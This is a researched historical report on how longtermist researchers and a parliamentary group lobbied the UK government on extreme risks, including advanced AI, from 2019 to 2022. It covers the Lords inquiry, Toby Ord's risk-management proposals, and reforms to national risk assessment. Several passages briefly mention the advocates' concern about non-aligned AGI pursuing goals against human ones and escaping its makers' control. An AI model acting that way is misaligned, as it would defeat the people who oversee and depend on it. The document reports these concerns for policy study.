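# Longtermist policy advocacy to the UK government on AI risk, 2019–2022

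## Who the advocates were and how the British government could be reached

Between 2019 and 2022 a small group of researchers, former civil servants and parliamentarians urged the British government to prepare for catastrophes, including one caused by advanced artificial intelligence, that would be far larger than the floods and power cuts of ordinary emergency planning. Most of the group worked in or around four organisations: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford; and the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. These organisations shared donors and sometimes staff, and much of their thinking came from longtermism, a school of moral philosophy.

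### The ideas

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection of essays for policymakers and donors, includes the strongest version of this view, from the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. They argue that future people matter as much as present ones and may be enormously more numerous, so an action that puts the far future on a slightly better path outweighs one whose benefits soon stop. The obvious objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of an action a thousand years out. The longtermist's best reply is to point to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Neither can be undone, so lowering the odds this century matters for every century after it.

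The effective altruism movement paid people to put longtermism into practice. Its members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and they favour problems that are important, neglected and tractable. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says these criteria are the main thing it takes from effective altruism, and that it also draws on ideas from private-sector risk management and civil service reform.

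People can worry about these risks without accepting the arithmetic about future people. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER, argues in the same collection that this is the first century in which one species can decide the fate of the whole biosphere, and a person who cares only about people now alive can accept most of his reasoning. CLTR writes to officials in similarly plain terms about "extreme risks", meaning high-impact threats with global reach, and compares preparing for them to buying insurance. An official could therefore adopt a recommendation without accepting longtermism. That helped the advocates, but it also makes their successes harder to identify, because a longtermist proposal for better risk planning looks much like anyone else's.

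The case for acting on AI was harder to make. Advocates feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and in particular "non-aligned" AGI, which would pursue aims that conflict with human ones. In 2019 the best-known language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, could write a few plausible paragraphs, and ChatGPT would not be released for another three years.

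Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) told the APPG's first general meeting in 2017, according to CSER's account, that the true potential of a technology such as AI may stay unknown for many years, but that people can most easily influence its development now. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can steer a technology early on but don't yet know where to steer it, and by the time they know, the industry is hard to change. The dilemma is also a reason for caution about regulating early, since a rule written in 2019 for systems that nobody had built might well have been a bad one. Amanda Askell, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, makes a more modest proposal in her chapter of *The Long View*. She wants people to gather information about AI progress and its effects, fund safe development, and work on the collective action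 problems that could undermine both. The last of these most needs a state, because a developer that slows down for safety may lose ground to one that doesn't.

In another chapter, Tyler John and MacAskill trace political short-termism to uncertainty about the future, cognitive bias, elections, and time inconsistency, which is the habit of dropping a long-range plan when it is time to pay for it. On this view, ministers would not address AGI unless someone prompted them.

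The case for starting with Britain rested on its international influence. *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a 2023 profile by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, cites DeepMind's presence in London, the research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, and the country's permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Some of the case dates from after ChatGPT, since the profile also cites the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host, but DeepMind and the two university centres were already there in 2019.

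### The organisations and their money

CLTR began as Alpenglow Group Limited, a company limited by guarantee. The company-data site Endole dates it to 11 November 2019, and the Companies House register lists Angus Mercer, a former official at the Department for International Development, as a director from that day. Four more people joined the board in 2020: Niel Bowerman, who gave his occupation as AI policy specialist; the researchers Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson; and, in December, Sophie Dannreuther. The think tank was using its present name by June 2021. Founders Pledge counted nine staff in 2023, and CLTR was probably smaller before then.

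Its main backer was Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and, later, CSER. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. A panel of five or six recommenders scores each application, and the donors decide how much to trust each recommender. A formula then turns the scores into grant amounts, which the donors may adjust. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the first of the three lists, includes all four organisations. The second list is its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), and the third comes from Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022). In the table below, GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI.

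| Recipient | First half of 2021 | Second half of 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR (as Alpenglow) | $1,013,000 | $885,000 | $908,000 |
| GovAI | $17,000 | $591,000 | none listed |
| FHI | $495,000 | none listed | none listed |
| CSER | $182,000 | none listed | none listed |
| APPG for Future Generations | $171,000 | none listed | none listed |

The sums for FHI and CSER include support for their collaborations with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university groups with spending their universities make difficult. All but $34,000 of the total came from Tallinn, and about two thirds of it went to CLTR. The figures are for recommended grants, and the fund warns that some might fall through, but CLTR seems to have received its money. The think tank's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists over $2.8 million from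 the fund by June 2022, which matches the total of its three awards. The fund also says that its method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. The grants are therefore evidence that Tallinn believed in the work and a few advisers were enthusiastic about it, but they are little evidence of how effective altruists in general rated it.

According to the same entry, CLTR also had $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation and over £1 million from a private foundation concerned mainly with impact investing, social responsibility and poorer countries.

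CSER had dealt with Westminster the longest of the advocates. Rees, Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price founded it as an academic centre in 2012, and by 2017 its staff were meeting civil servants and had sent submissions to parliamentary committees on science and on AI. Both people who ran the APPG from 2019 were CSER research affiliates, and Haydn Belfield of CSER gave the group some of his time.

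FHI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, supplied much of the theory. Toby Ord, who wrote the foreword to *The Long View*, worked there, as did the GovAI team, which studied how states and companies might manage advanced AI. GovAI left FHI during 2021. The grant lists include it under FHI in the first half of that year and under its own name in the second, when the Centre for Effective Altruism received the money on its behalf. FHI and CSER also had research grants and donations from other sources, so the figures in the table are a small part of what the two centres spent.

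The parliamentary group ran on much less. An APPG is an informal, registered group of MPs and peers who share an interest. It has no formal powers or public funding, so outsiders often pay for its secretariat, the staff who arrange meetings and draft papers. Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, started this one in autumn 2017, according to Sam Hilton's *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (2021). Jones and two fellow students had studied how other countries represent future generations and concluded that an APPG would be a good first step for Britain. Volunteers kept it going until March 2019, when Hilton, a former civil servant who had founded Effective Altruism London, took over with Caroline Baylon, whose background was in defence and foresight.

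The first impact report of the APPG for Future Generations puts the cost of the fifteen months to May 2020 at about £38,000, which paid for one full-time post split between two people. The report estimates that the cost would have been nearer £80,000 if both had been paid what they could have earned elsewhere. The funders were the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley charity, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For the following thirteen months, *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) gives a cost of £63,500 and 1.7 full-time posts; Natasha Brian had joined as a junior member of staff. Sam Hilton writes in a later review that he failed to raise enough money to expand, and from February 2021 he cut his time to one day a week.

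Because there were so few advocates, their organisations overlapped. A Centre for the Study of Existential Risk page lists eleven authors for *Future Proof*, the 2021 report that set out the advocates' proposals, including four directors of CLTR as well as Ord, Belfield and Hilton. When two of these organisations backed the same idea, a minister was often hearing from the same group of colleagues both times.

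### Where an outsider could put in an idea

Ministers and the officials who draft for them shape most British policy. Advisers in Number 10, the Prime Minister's small office, can make a subject a higher priority for every department, but only a few subjects at a time. The Cabinet Office coordinates the departments. In these years its Civil Contingencies Secretariat compiled the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the main risks to the country, whose public version is the National Risk Register. The Office for AI, set up in 2018 under both the business and the culture departments, led civilian AI policy. The Ministry of Defence made its own decisions about military AI.

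The easiest way to reach the government is to answer a call for evidence, a public invitation to send written views by a deadline. Departments issue these calls before they write a strategy. Their weakness is that anyone can respond, so a think tank's submission arrives alongside everyone else's. Meetings happen earlier and can have more influence. An official who has just been assigned a strategy may want help from someone who knows the subject, and may later show that person a draft. A few outsiders also work inside a department for a time. Little of this is recorded publicly.

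The Treasury sets each department's budget in a spending review, which covers one year or several. Any proposal that needs funding has to get into a department's bid before the review is settled, or compete for money that ministers have already promised elsewhere.

Parliament writes little policy, but it can make ministers respond. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers who investigate a subject, take evidence and publish recommendations, to which the government replies. It can send for witnesses and documents, which an APPG cannot. The APPG's report cites a 2013 study by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell for the claim that governments carry out about 40% of select committee recommendations. That study covered the House of Commons, and many of the recommendations were for small changes, so the figure is a rough guide to how often governments would carry out bold proposals from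 a Lords committee. Members can also ask questions, hold debates and introduce private members' bills. Brian and Hilton describe such bills as mostly campaigning devices that rarely become law, though a bill does oblige the government to state a position.

### The years 2019 to 2022

Westminster had little attention to spare in 2019. A minority government was fighting over Brexit and lost more votes in Parliament than any government had in a single year, and the Supreme Court ruled that its suspension of Parliament was unlawful. Hilton remembers poorly attended events and a Commons too busy to think about why it never thought ahead. The December election gave the Conservatives a large majority, and interest picked up for about three months. Then came Covid-19. The dates that matter most after that are these:

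- March 2020: Britain enters its first lockdown, and parliamentary meetings soon move online.
- November 2020: the Treasury settles most budgets for one year only, because of the pandemic.
- March 2021: the government publishes the Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy.
- June 2021: CLTR publishes *Future Proof*.
- September 2021: the National AI Strategy appears.
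- October 2021: a spending review fixes budgets for three years.
- December 2021: a House of Lords committee reports on extreme risks.
- June 2022: the Ministry of Defence publishes its Defence AI Strategy.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

The pandemic gave the advocates an opportunity to influence the government, but it is also the biggest obstacle to measuring their influence. After March 2020, many people with no interest in longtermism also wanted the state to plan better for disasters, so the government might have reformed its risk assessment in 2021 even without the advocates.

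### How to tell influence from coincidence

There are therefore four questions to answer about each episode: what the advocates asked for and in what words, who carried the request, what changed afterwards on paper and then in practice, and who else wanted the same thing. Advocates have the least reason to dwell on the last question. Brian and Hilton's main advice to others is to make sure "you are pushing on doors that will open if pushed", and they add that there is no benefit in pushing for what will happen anyway. From outside, it is hard to tell a change that needed a push from one that would have happened without it.

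Hilton scores the APPG's results with two percentages, which partly address this problem. The attribution share is the percentage of the outside work behind a change that one organisation claims as its own, and all organisations' shares add up to 100%. The counterfactual share is the estimated chance that the change would not have happened without that organisation, and these shares need not add up to 100%. If three groups put equal effort into winning an inquiry, each has an attribution share of a third. Each has a counterfactual share of 100% if the inquiry needed all three, but zero if any two would have been enough. A brief intervention at the right moment can have a small attribution share but a high counterfactual share.

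Both numbers are judgements, usually made by people with a stake in them. Brian and Hilton say that one purpose of their report was to show funders what an active APPG can do. They also call attribution "incredibly difficult" in such a crowded field. A claim is better supported when a government document closely repeats an advocate's proposal, or when an official with no stake in the matter confirms the story, than when it rests on a self-assigned percentage. Even then, the government may not carry out what it promised. Looking back after five years, Hilton found that policy had moved less than he had hoped when he first reported the wins, and that other organisations had done much of the follow-up needed to turn commitments into changes.

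## A parliamentary group and the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks

Cambridge students set up the APPG for Future Generations in October 2017 and launched it in Parliament three months later. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which hosted the secretariat, reported that the group started with 18 MPs and peers. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, chaired it. Martin Rees, another founding member, called future generations "the ultimate unrepresented constituency".

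The group grew slowly in its first year. It had 23 members when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over as paid staff in March 2019. It held an event about every three months, and most attendees were outside guests. Bambos Charalambous, another Labour MP, now co-chaired it with Lord Bird, founder of *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell on the street.

Hilton and Baylon planned to research policy, recruit parliamentarians and then campaign through them. In the fifteen months to May 2020, with about £38,000 and one full-time post, the APPG for Future Generations ran 11 events and grew to 75 members, spread fairly evenly across the two Houses and the parties. More members also came to events, which is a better sign than membership growth because joining commits an MP to nothing. The staff also counted uses of the phrase "future generations" in Parliament. These rose by 40%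 over the period, partly because of debates on a bill that Lord Bird himself had introduced.

Before the December 2019 election, researchers at FHI and CSER signed a letter to party leaders and the people drafting manifestos, but the secretariat found no evidence that it had influenced any of them. Hilton had almost finished a report to funders, admitting to "almost no impact", when the House of Lords agreed to a request from the group.

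### The request for an inquiry

The Lords appoint a few special inquiry committees each year. Each one investigates a single subject for about a year, reports and dissolves. Members of the House propose more subjects than there are places. Rees asked for a committee on how Britain assesses and plans for risks, including risks other than pandemics. The APPG's secretariat worked with him on the request, and 16 other members of the group supported it. The House set up only three such committees in 2020, and it appointed this one on 15 October.

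The group had gained an inquiry it could never have paid for itself. The committee would have its own clerk and staff, and a select committee's power to make the government give evidence and reply. When the secretariat told funders what this was worth, it relied on the estimate that governments carry out about 40% of such committees' recommendations. The request also seems to have taken very little staff time. "Other campaigns & support", the heading that best fits it, took 5%, or about three weeks' work, compared with a quarter for the campaign for Lord Bird's bill and a fifth for the group's own inquiry into long-term policymaking.

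It is harder to say how much credit the secretariat deserves. Its own report argues that an inquiry would have been unlikely without the secretariat, because nobody else was asking for one and other people were focused on pandemics. Rees's part is supported by someone with no stake in the story. When peers debated the committee's report in January 2023, the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe described it as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by him, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The evidence for the secretariat's part comes mainly from its own account. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, also credits the group with supporting Rees but offers no separate evidence. Rees was eminent enough to have made the request alone, but with only three places available,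 16 more names may well have helped.

### What longtermists told the committee

Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, chaired the twelve-member committee, which included Rees. Between November 2020 and June 2021 it heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions, and it received 99 written submissions. Longtermist researchers supplied only a few of these. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at FHI, gave oral evidence on biological weapons, and the committee quoted her on the first page of its introduction. In *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, Whittlestone and Hobson proposed a way to define and classify extreme risks, including existential ones. They also urged the peers to consider how such risks arise from wider political and technological systems and bear on global justice.

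Toby Ord of FHI made the most detailed proposal. In *Three lines of defence*, he wanted the government to manage extreme risks with a structure that banks and other large companies use. The people who run an activity manage its risks from day to day. A central risk office sets standards and checks that they do so. Auditors independent of both look for what both have missed.

His first line was eight small units inside existing departments, with 24 officials in total. He insisted that the units belong fully to their departments and not act as outposts of the centre.

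| Unit | Where it would sit | Main job | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | Follow AI progress, support safety research, bring in technical experts | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department | Prepare for engineered as well as natural pandemics | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | Plan for warming of more than six degrees | 3 | £259,000 |
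| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | Make military AI safer and rehearse extreme events | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | Protect the grid from storms and attacks | 2 | £182,000 |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | Commission work on AI, biosecurity and forecasting | 3 | £248,000 |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | Reform risk assessment and the rules for valuing long-term spending | 2 | £182,000 |
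| International | Foreign Office | Seek treaties and stronger inspection | 2 | £172,000 |

The second line was a new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks and an Office for Risk Management, 11 people in total. The adviser would answer for the whole government's handling of these risks and take charge of the National Security Risk Assessment. Ord wanted someone senior enough to push departments into action, with the Cabinet Secretary's open support and considerable independence from politicians.

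The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, a legally separate body outside government that could raise its own money. Its 13 staff would audit the work of the departments and the adviser and recommend changes. On AI, for example, three officials in the business department would follow the technology and run projects, and one person in the adviser's office would coordinate with them. An AI specialist at the institute would make recommendations independently of both, and the adviser would decide which to carry out.

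The three lines would cost £4.12 million a year. Ord added £4.14 million a year for the adviser to spend on first projects, which brought the total to £8.26 million. The project money included £2.19 million for AI and £1.63 million for defence and cybersecurity. Most of the AI share would pay for technical experts to work across government, and the rest would pay for a team of six to monitor AI research and its effects. Ord also wanted a pool of computing power for safety researchers, which he left for officials to cost.

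He argued for the spending by citing his estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI about one in ten. He told the peers that these were rough personal figures and that other experts would differ. An official who thought them a hundred times too high could still find £8 million a year cheap. The main difficulty is estimating whether 48 people could lower the odds by a useful amount, which is much harder than estimating their cost.

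Ord also reported that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 suitable people had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. This would have been practical help for a short-staffed government, but it also meant that the community proposing the new institutions might partly fund and staff them. The overlap extended to the evidence, since Ord's account of the flaws in British risk planning consisted of extracts from a paper by Hilton and Baylon, the staff of the group that had helped to request the inquiry.

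In *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021), Ord revised the plan, replacing the Deputy National Security Adviser with a Chief Risk Officer, a title more familiar in business. The new officer could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for it. The officer would report to both the Cabinet Secretary and an oversight committee under the head of the institute, much as a company's risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board.

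### The committee's report

On 3 December 2021 the House of Lords committee, whose formal subject was "Risk Assessment and Risk Planning", published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee concluded that the National Security Risk Assessment did not deserve the confidence that officials placed in it. Members thought the assessment was biased against unlikely risks that would do great damage, and weak on slow-moving risks and on disasters that set off others. They had read the less secret of its two versions and believed that much of it should be public.

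The committee and the longtermists agreed on all this but disagreed about what to do next. The peers argued that the government should spend less effort forecasting particular disasters and more on general resilience, meaning the ability to absorb any shock and recover from it. They reasoned that planners seldom guess the next disaster correctly, and Britain had just faced a coronavirus after preparing for influenza. Ord used the same example to argue that planners should take a wider range of risks seriously. General resilience has a limit that matters a great deal to longtermists, because nobody can recover from extinction. A country can cope well with power cuts and still do nothing to prevent the release of an engineered virus or a dangerous AI system. The committee partly allowed for this by asking for a short list of very grave risks that need specialised plans.

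The inquiry also defined extreme risk more broadly than the advocates did. Its definition covered events that would do widespread damage to British society and hinder the government's strategic aims, even if they struck only one region. A reservoir failure could therefore appear in the same report as a pandemic. This breadth made the subject easier for ministers to recognise, but it made existential risk only a small part of the subject.

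The committee wrote little about AI in its report, though it had chosen AI as one of the subjects for oral evidence. In their summary, the peers warned that hostile people could misuse new technologies that also have good uses, but the advocates were at least as concerned about AI systems escaping their makers' control. The report's boxed case studies cover climate change, space weather, biological security, Covid-19, a volcanic eruption and a reservoir, and none of its 30 recommendations mentions AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, put the matter more strongly in the January 2023 debate, naming AGI alongside climate change as a risk for which the committee had found assessment and planning inadequate (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). ChatGPT had come out six weeks earlier, which may have influenced his choice of example.

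### The government's reply

Ministers replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. They accepted nine of the 30 recommendations outright, agreed with the principle of 18, and put off a decision on renaming the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The two they rejected had little to do with the longtermists' concerns. One would have legally required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited continuity plans, and the other would have paid volunteers for working days they miss during an emergency.

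The table follows Ord's main proposals through to the government's answer, where the committee took up something similar.

| What Ord proposed | What the Lords committee recommended | How the Cabinet Office replied |
|---|---|---|
| One senior official to answer for all extreme risks, later called a Chief Risk Officer | A Government Chief Risk Officer, at the head of a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience | Agreed with the principle; would consider the post after a review of crisis capabilities and the Covid-19 inquiry |
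| An independent institute to audit and advise | Audits by the new office, with a standing council of outside experts | Would work through existing bodies and pilot new standards for emergency planning |
| A risk assessment that takes in unlikely and emerging risks | Look ahead five years instead of two, and 15 years for unlikely, slow-moving and the most serious risks | Up to five years for some risks; no commitment to 15 |
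| Regular ratings of how vulnerable the country is | Plot each risk by impact and vulnerability as well as by impact and likelihood | Would consider it, and would explain more clearly how the existing method treats vulnerability |
| A biological security unit | Renew the Biological Security Strategy and publish a plan to carry it out | Accepted; work on a new strategy had already begun |
| An AI risk unit | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI |

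The Chief Risk Officer is the closest match. Ord and the committee both used that title and wanted the official's team to be a non-departmental public body, which works at a distance from ministers. But companies have had chief risk officers for years, and many witnesses, including the former Cabinet minister Sir Oliver Letwin and the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, wanted some kind of independent body. The committee could easily have reached this recommendation without Ord.

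Ministers had a reasonable objection to a powerful central officer. Under the existing system, each Secretary of State answers for the risks in their own department, and the Cabinet Office feared that such an officer would weaken that responsibility. Ord had tried to address this concern by proposing that departments keep daily management of their risks and the central official hold them accountable for it. The committee could reply that the existing system was not working well, since the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no power to audit a department's plans.

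Even the nine recommendations the government accepted show less influence than they seem to. Ministers said they had already identified many of the improvements through their own reviews and those of other bodies. When the committee asked them to restore a ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards, which had stopped meeting in 2019, they answered that a replacement already existed. They had also promised a year earlier, in the Integrated Review, to renew the Biological Security Strategy.

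The committee may have had some of its influence before it published anything. It held two private conversations with successive Paymasters General, the ministers then responsible, about changes to the National Security Risk Assessment. The Cabinet Office later said it had worked closely with the committee on the subject. Officials were reviewing the assessment anyway, and several hundred people contributed to the review.

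By January 2023 the Cabinet Office had created a resilience directorate for planning and a separate unit for responding to crises, as Neville-Rolfe told the House of Lords. Another peer asked in the debate what progress ministers had made with the planned head of resilience, who would oversee departments' emergency planning. These changes come nearest to Ord's second line, but the directorate is part of the Cabinet Office, so the government was still checking its own work.

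### The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

The group's best-known campaign, for Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, achieved less at Westminster. The bill would have required the government to set long-term goals for national wellbeing and report on its progress. Ministers would have had to publish an assessment of how each change in policy, tax or spending would affect future generations. A UK commissioner would have spoken for those generations, as a commissioner already did in Wales, and a joint committee of both Houses would have examined the government's record.

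Lord Bird's office and *The Big Issue* led the campaign, and the APPG's staff helped with drafting, events and the press. Labour and the Greens both promised a bill of this kind at the 2019 election, though the secretariat says Labour's promise was independent of it. In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood. The staff then helped redesign it to appeal to a Parliament with a large Conservative majority.

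The campaign for the bill had no trouble getting publicity. Brian and Hilton report that 66 MPs from eight parties met young supporters during one week in January 2021, and that a campaign report on public attitudes to long-term thinking appeared in 266 media pieces. Lord Bird introduced the new version of the bill in May 2021, after it came first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills. The Conservative MP Simon Fell took up a version in the Commons the next month. Founders Pledge counted more than 70 MPs and 40 peers as supporters.

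Few people opposed the bill. Brian and Hilton mention three peers who spoke against it in the Lords debate, but give neither their names nor their reasons. The opposition that mattered came from the government. When Lord Bird, Fell and 15 MPs wrote to the Attorney General about the rights of future generations, the Attorney General's office raised concerns about the bill, said existing mechanisms were sufficient, and pointed to the government's climate policies.

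The bill did not become law. It would have put new duties on every department, and a government with a large majority had no need to accept them. The inquiry needed only the agreement of the Lords, and it required ministers only to reply.

The idea did better in Scotland, where the secretariat helped the MP Philippa Whitford draft a resolution that her party, the SNP, passed in November 2020. The party's next manifesto promised to make public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. Brian and Hilton put both the APPG's attribution share and its counterfactual share at 95%. They acknowledge that the Welsh commissioner helped, and that other charities were already pressing for a law on sustainable development, the term the manifesto used. For Westminster, they advise spending less effort on the bill in its existing form and looking for smaller changes in the same direction.

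## Changing how the government assesses national risks

In November 2020, as the Lords committee began its work, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon published a criticism of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Departments write emergency plans for the risks in the NSRA, so if a risk is left out, there may be no official responsible for preparing for it. Hilton and Baylon wanted the government to change the rules for deciding which risks to include.

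### Why the assessment left out risks such as advanced AI

For each risk, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", estimated how likely it was and scored its effects from 1 to 5. Ministers could then compare risks on a chart, and departments used the scenarios as the starting point for their plans.

Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told the Lords committee that this method missed unfamiliar dangers. Part of the problem was the time limit. Until 2019, the assessment covered the next five years and included some discussion of the longer term. That year, officials cut the period to two years and removed much of the longer-term material. In 2020, an official could reasonably have concluded that an AI system would almost certainly not escape human control by 2022, but the process gave officials no place to consider whether one might by 2030. Hilton's own example was disinformation,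 which had been growing for years but entered the public register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G equipment.

Officials also left out any scenario they thought less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Hilton objected that this forced them to exclude some risks based on guesses, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event with much accuracy. The risk from AGI is especially hard to estimate. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century averages about one in a thousand a year, a hundred times the threshold. An official who thought Ord's figure was a thousand times too high would have left the risk out, and neither of them had data to settle the disagreement.

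Where officials had data, they relied heavily on recent events. They added volcanic ash to the assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s already suggested that such an eruption was likely. They had no past events to consult for AGI.

The government defined a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible form of a risk, after discounting highly unlikely variations. Hilton argued that in practice "reasonable" also meant reasonable to plan for. Officials chose the influenza scenario partly based on what the National Health Service could be expected to prepare for, then treated it as a measure of how bad influenza could get. The financial crisis in the 2020 register appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than the one in other government estimates. This approach tends to replace catastrophes too large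 for any emergency service to handle with more manageable ones before anyone compares them with other risks.

The assessment could also understate the risks it did include, because the top impact score, 5, covered everything from 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of economic damage upwards. Each band for deaths was roughly five times the size of the one below, and Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued. By the same arithmetic, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11.

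Hilton thought a two-year horizon was too short to capture the full range of risks, and perhaps too short for dangers such as floods, which can take a lot of planning or new infrastructure to address. He accepted that a short horizon suits risks that change quickly, and that other government documents looked further ahead. He did not think the system was bad by international standards, and he gave officials credit for publishing estimates that outsiders could check.

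### What Hilton and Baylon proposed

Hilton and Baylon interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants, mostly before the pandemic, and published *Risk management in the UK* on 12 November 2020. By then, Covid-19 had exposed weaknesses in how the government assessed and planned for risks. The latest National Risk Register had estimated that an emerging infectious disease could kill up to 100 people, and the country's pandemic influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown.

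They made six recommendations. Two were general: to learn lessons from Covid-19 that would help with other kinds of disaster, and to encourage other countries to improve their risk management. The other four would have changed the British system directly.

The NSRA would include unlikely and emerging risks, and officials would test their assumptions with exercises and "red teams", who look for what a plan has missed. They would also examine where the country was vulnerable, whatever the cause of a disaster. The government would consider replacing the reasonable worst case with two worst cases for each risk, one before any preparation and one after it, so that ministers could see what preparation would achieve. An independent body might review the entire classified assessment, as happens in Switzerland. A Chief Risk Officer with some independence from ministers would hold them to account for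 their departments' plans. Ord and the Lords committee would also propose this post in 2021.

None of the six recommendations named AI. The assessment would have covered advanced AI as one of many emerging and uncertain risks, so an official with no interest in AGI could easily accept the proposals, but the government could also adopt a good part of them and still do little about AI.

### From the paper to the Integrated Review

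Two MPs wrote forewords to the paper, the Conservative Graham Stuart and Labour's Bambos Charalambous. Charalambous chaired the parliamentary group whose staff had written the paper, so officials probably gave more weight to Stuart's support. According to Brian and Hilton, someone appears to have sent the paper to John Bew, who was leading the government's Integrated Review of foreign and security policy.

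That same November, Cabinet Office staff emailed the secretariat to say that there would be a "National Risk Assessment methodology review" and that the team responsible would be in touch. It is hard to credit the paper for this, because governments seldom read a report, agree with it and decide on a review within three weeks. Officials may have known the argument already, since Hilton and Baylon had interviewed civil servants and sent an earlier version to a parliamentary committee. But it is at least as likely that the Cabinet Office had decided on a review for its own reasons, in a year when its pandemic planning had visibly failed.

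The APPG launched the paper at an online event in February 2021. Brian and Hilton's report lists 32 attendees: nine MPs, 14 peers, two senior civil servants and seven other civil service and parliamentary staff. An earlier passage in the report gives the attendance as "over 32 cross-party Parliamentarians and senior civil servants", which could easily be misread as more than 32 parliamentarians, when there were 23. This was a good turnout for a group with about a hundred members. The presence of the two senior civil servants mattered more than the total, because they worked on the subject.

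In March 2021 the government published the Integrated Review, which committed it "to review our approach to risk assessment". The Deputy National Security Adviser also sent Hilton a letter of thanks which, according to Brian and Hilton, acknowledged that his work had contributed to the Integrated Review. In June the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to research risk assessment.

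The letter is the best evidence the secretariat has, because it came from a senior official with nothing to gain from flattering a small charity. It is good evidence that people close to the Integrated Review had read Hilton's work and found it useful. It does not show that the government would have left out the promise without that work, and officials thank many people who contribute to a review. The commitment was also much vaguer than the paper. The government promised to review its approach, which did not commit it to lengthening the horizon or appointing a risk officer.

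### The resilience strategy and what it said about AI

The Integrated Review had also promised a National Resilience Strategy, which gave the advocates another chance to press for these reforms. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, launched a public call for evidence on it in July 2021. In her speech she told officials to follow the work of FHI to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) later quoted the passage as a sign of progress. Brian and Hilton say she also mentioned CSER and took central themes from *Future Proof*, which had come out the month before, but they called their own part in the resilience strategy unclear and probably small.

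The call for evidence was less ambitious than the speech. It listed rapid progress in AI among the emerging risks and recognised that existential risks needed separate treatment. But it suggested that where such risks were "statistically unlikely" it might "not be practicable for Government to plan for them". The government expected two university centres, CSER and FHI, to monitor these risks and report any change in their likelihood.

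Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) objected in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, a long reply that CSER sent to the Cabinet Office on 27 September. They argued that a low probability does not justify inaction, pointing out that the American and European space agencies prepare for a large asteroid strike even though the chance of one in the next century is perhaps one in a million. They also argued that many of these risks are not so unlikely over longer periods. In some models, the chance of nuclear war is as high as 1.17% a year, or nearly 60% over a lifetime. This is an upper estimate, and a nuclear war need not cause extinction, but the example shows how an annual figure can make a long-term danger look negligible. Finally, they asked what the government would do if CSER reported that a risk had risen, which the call for evidence had not explained.

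Maas and colleagues recommended that the government invest in ways for AI developers and others to make safety claims that outsiders can verify, especially about AI in critical infrastructure. These included independent audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and shared records of accidents. They also recommended that the government measure AI progress continuously, using technical benchmarks and research publications, and track the harm caused by systems already in use. They thought that relying on occasional meetings with experts made governments too slow to learn about AI. This advice would have been useful whether AGI was five years away or fifty, since a government that tracks progress has less need to predict when it will arrive.

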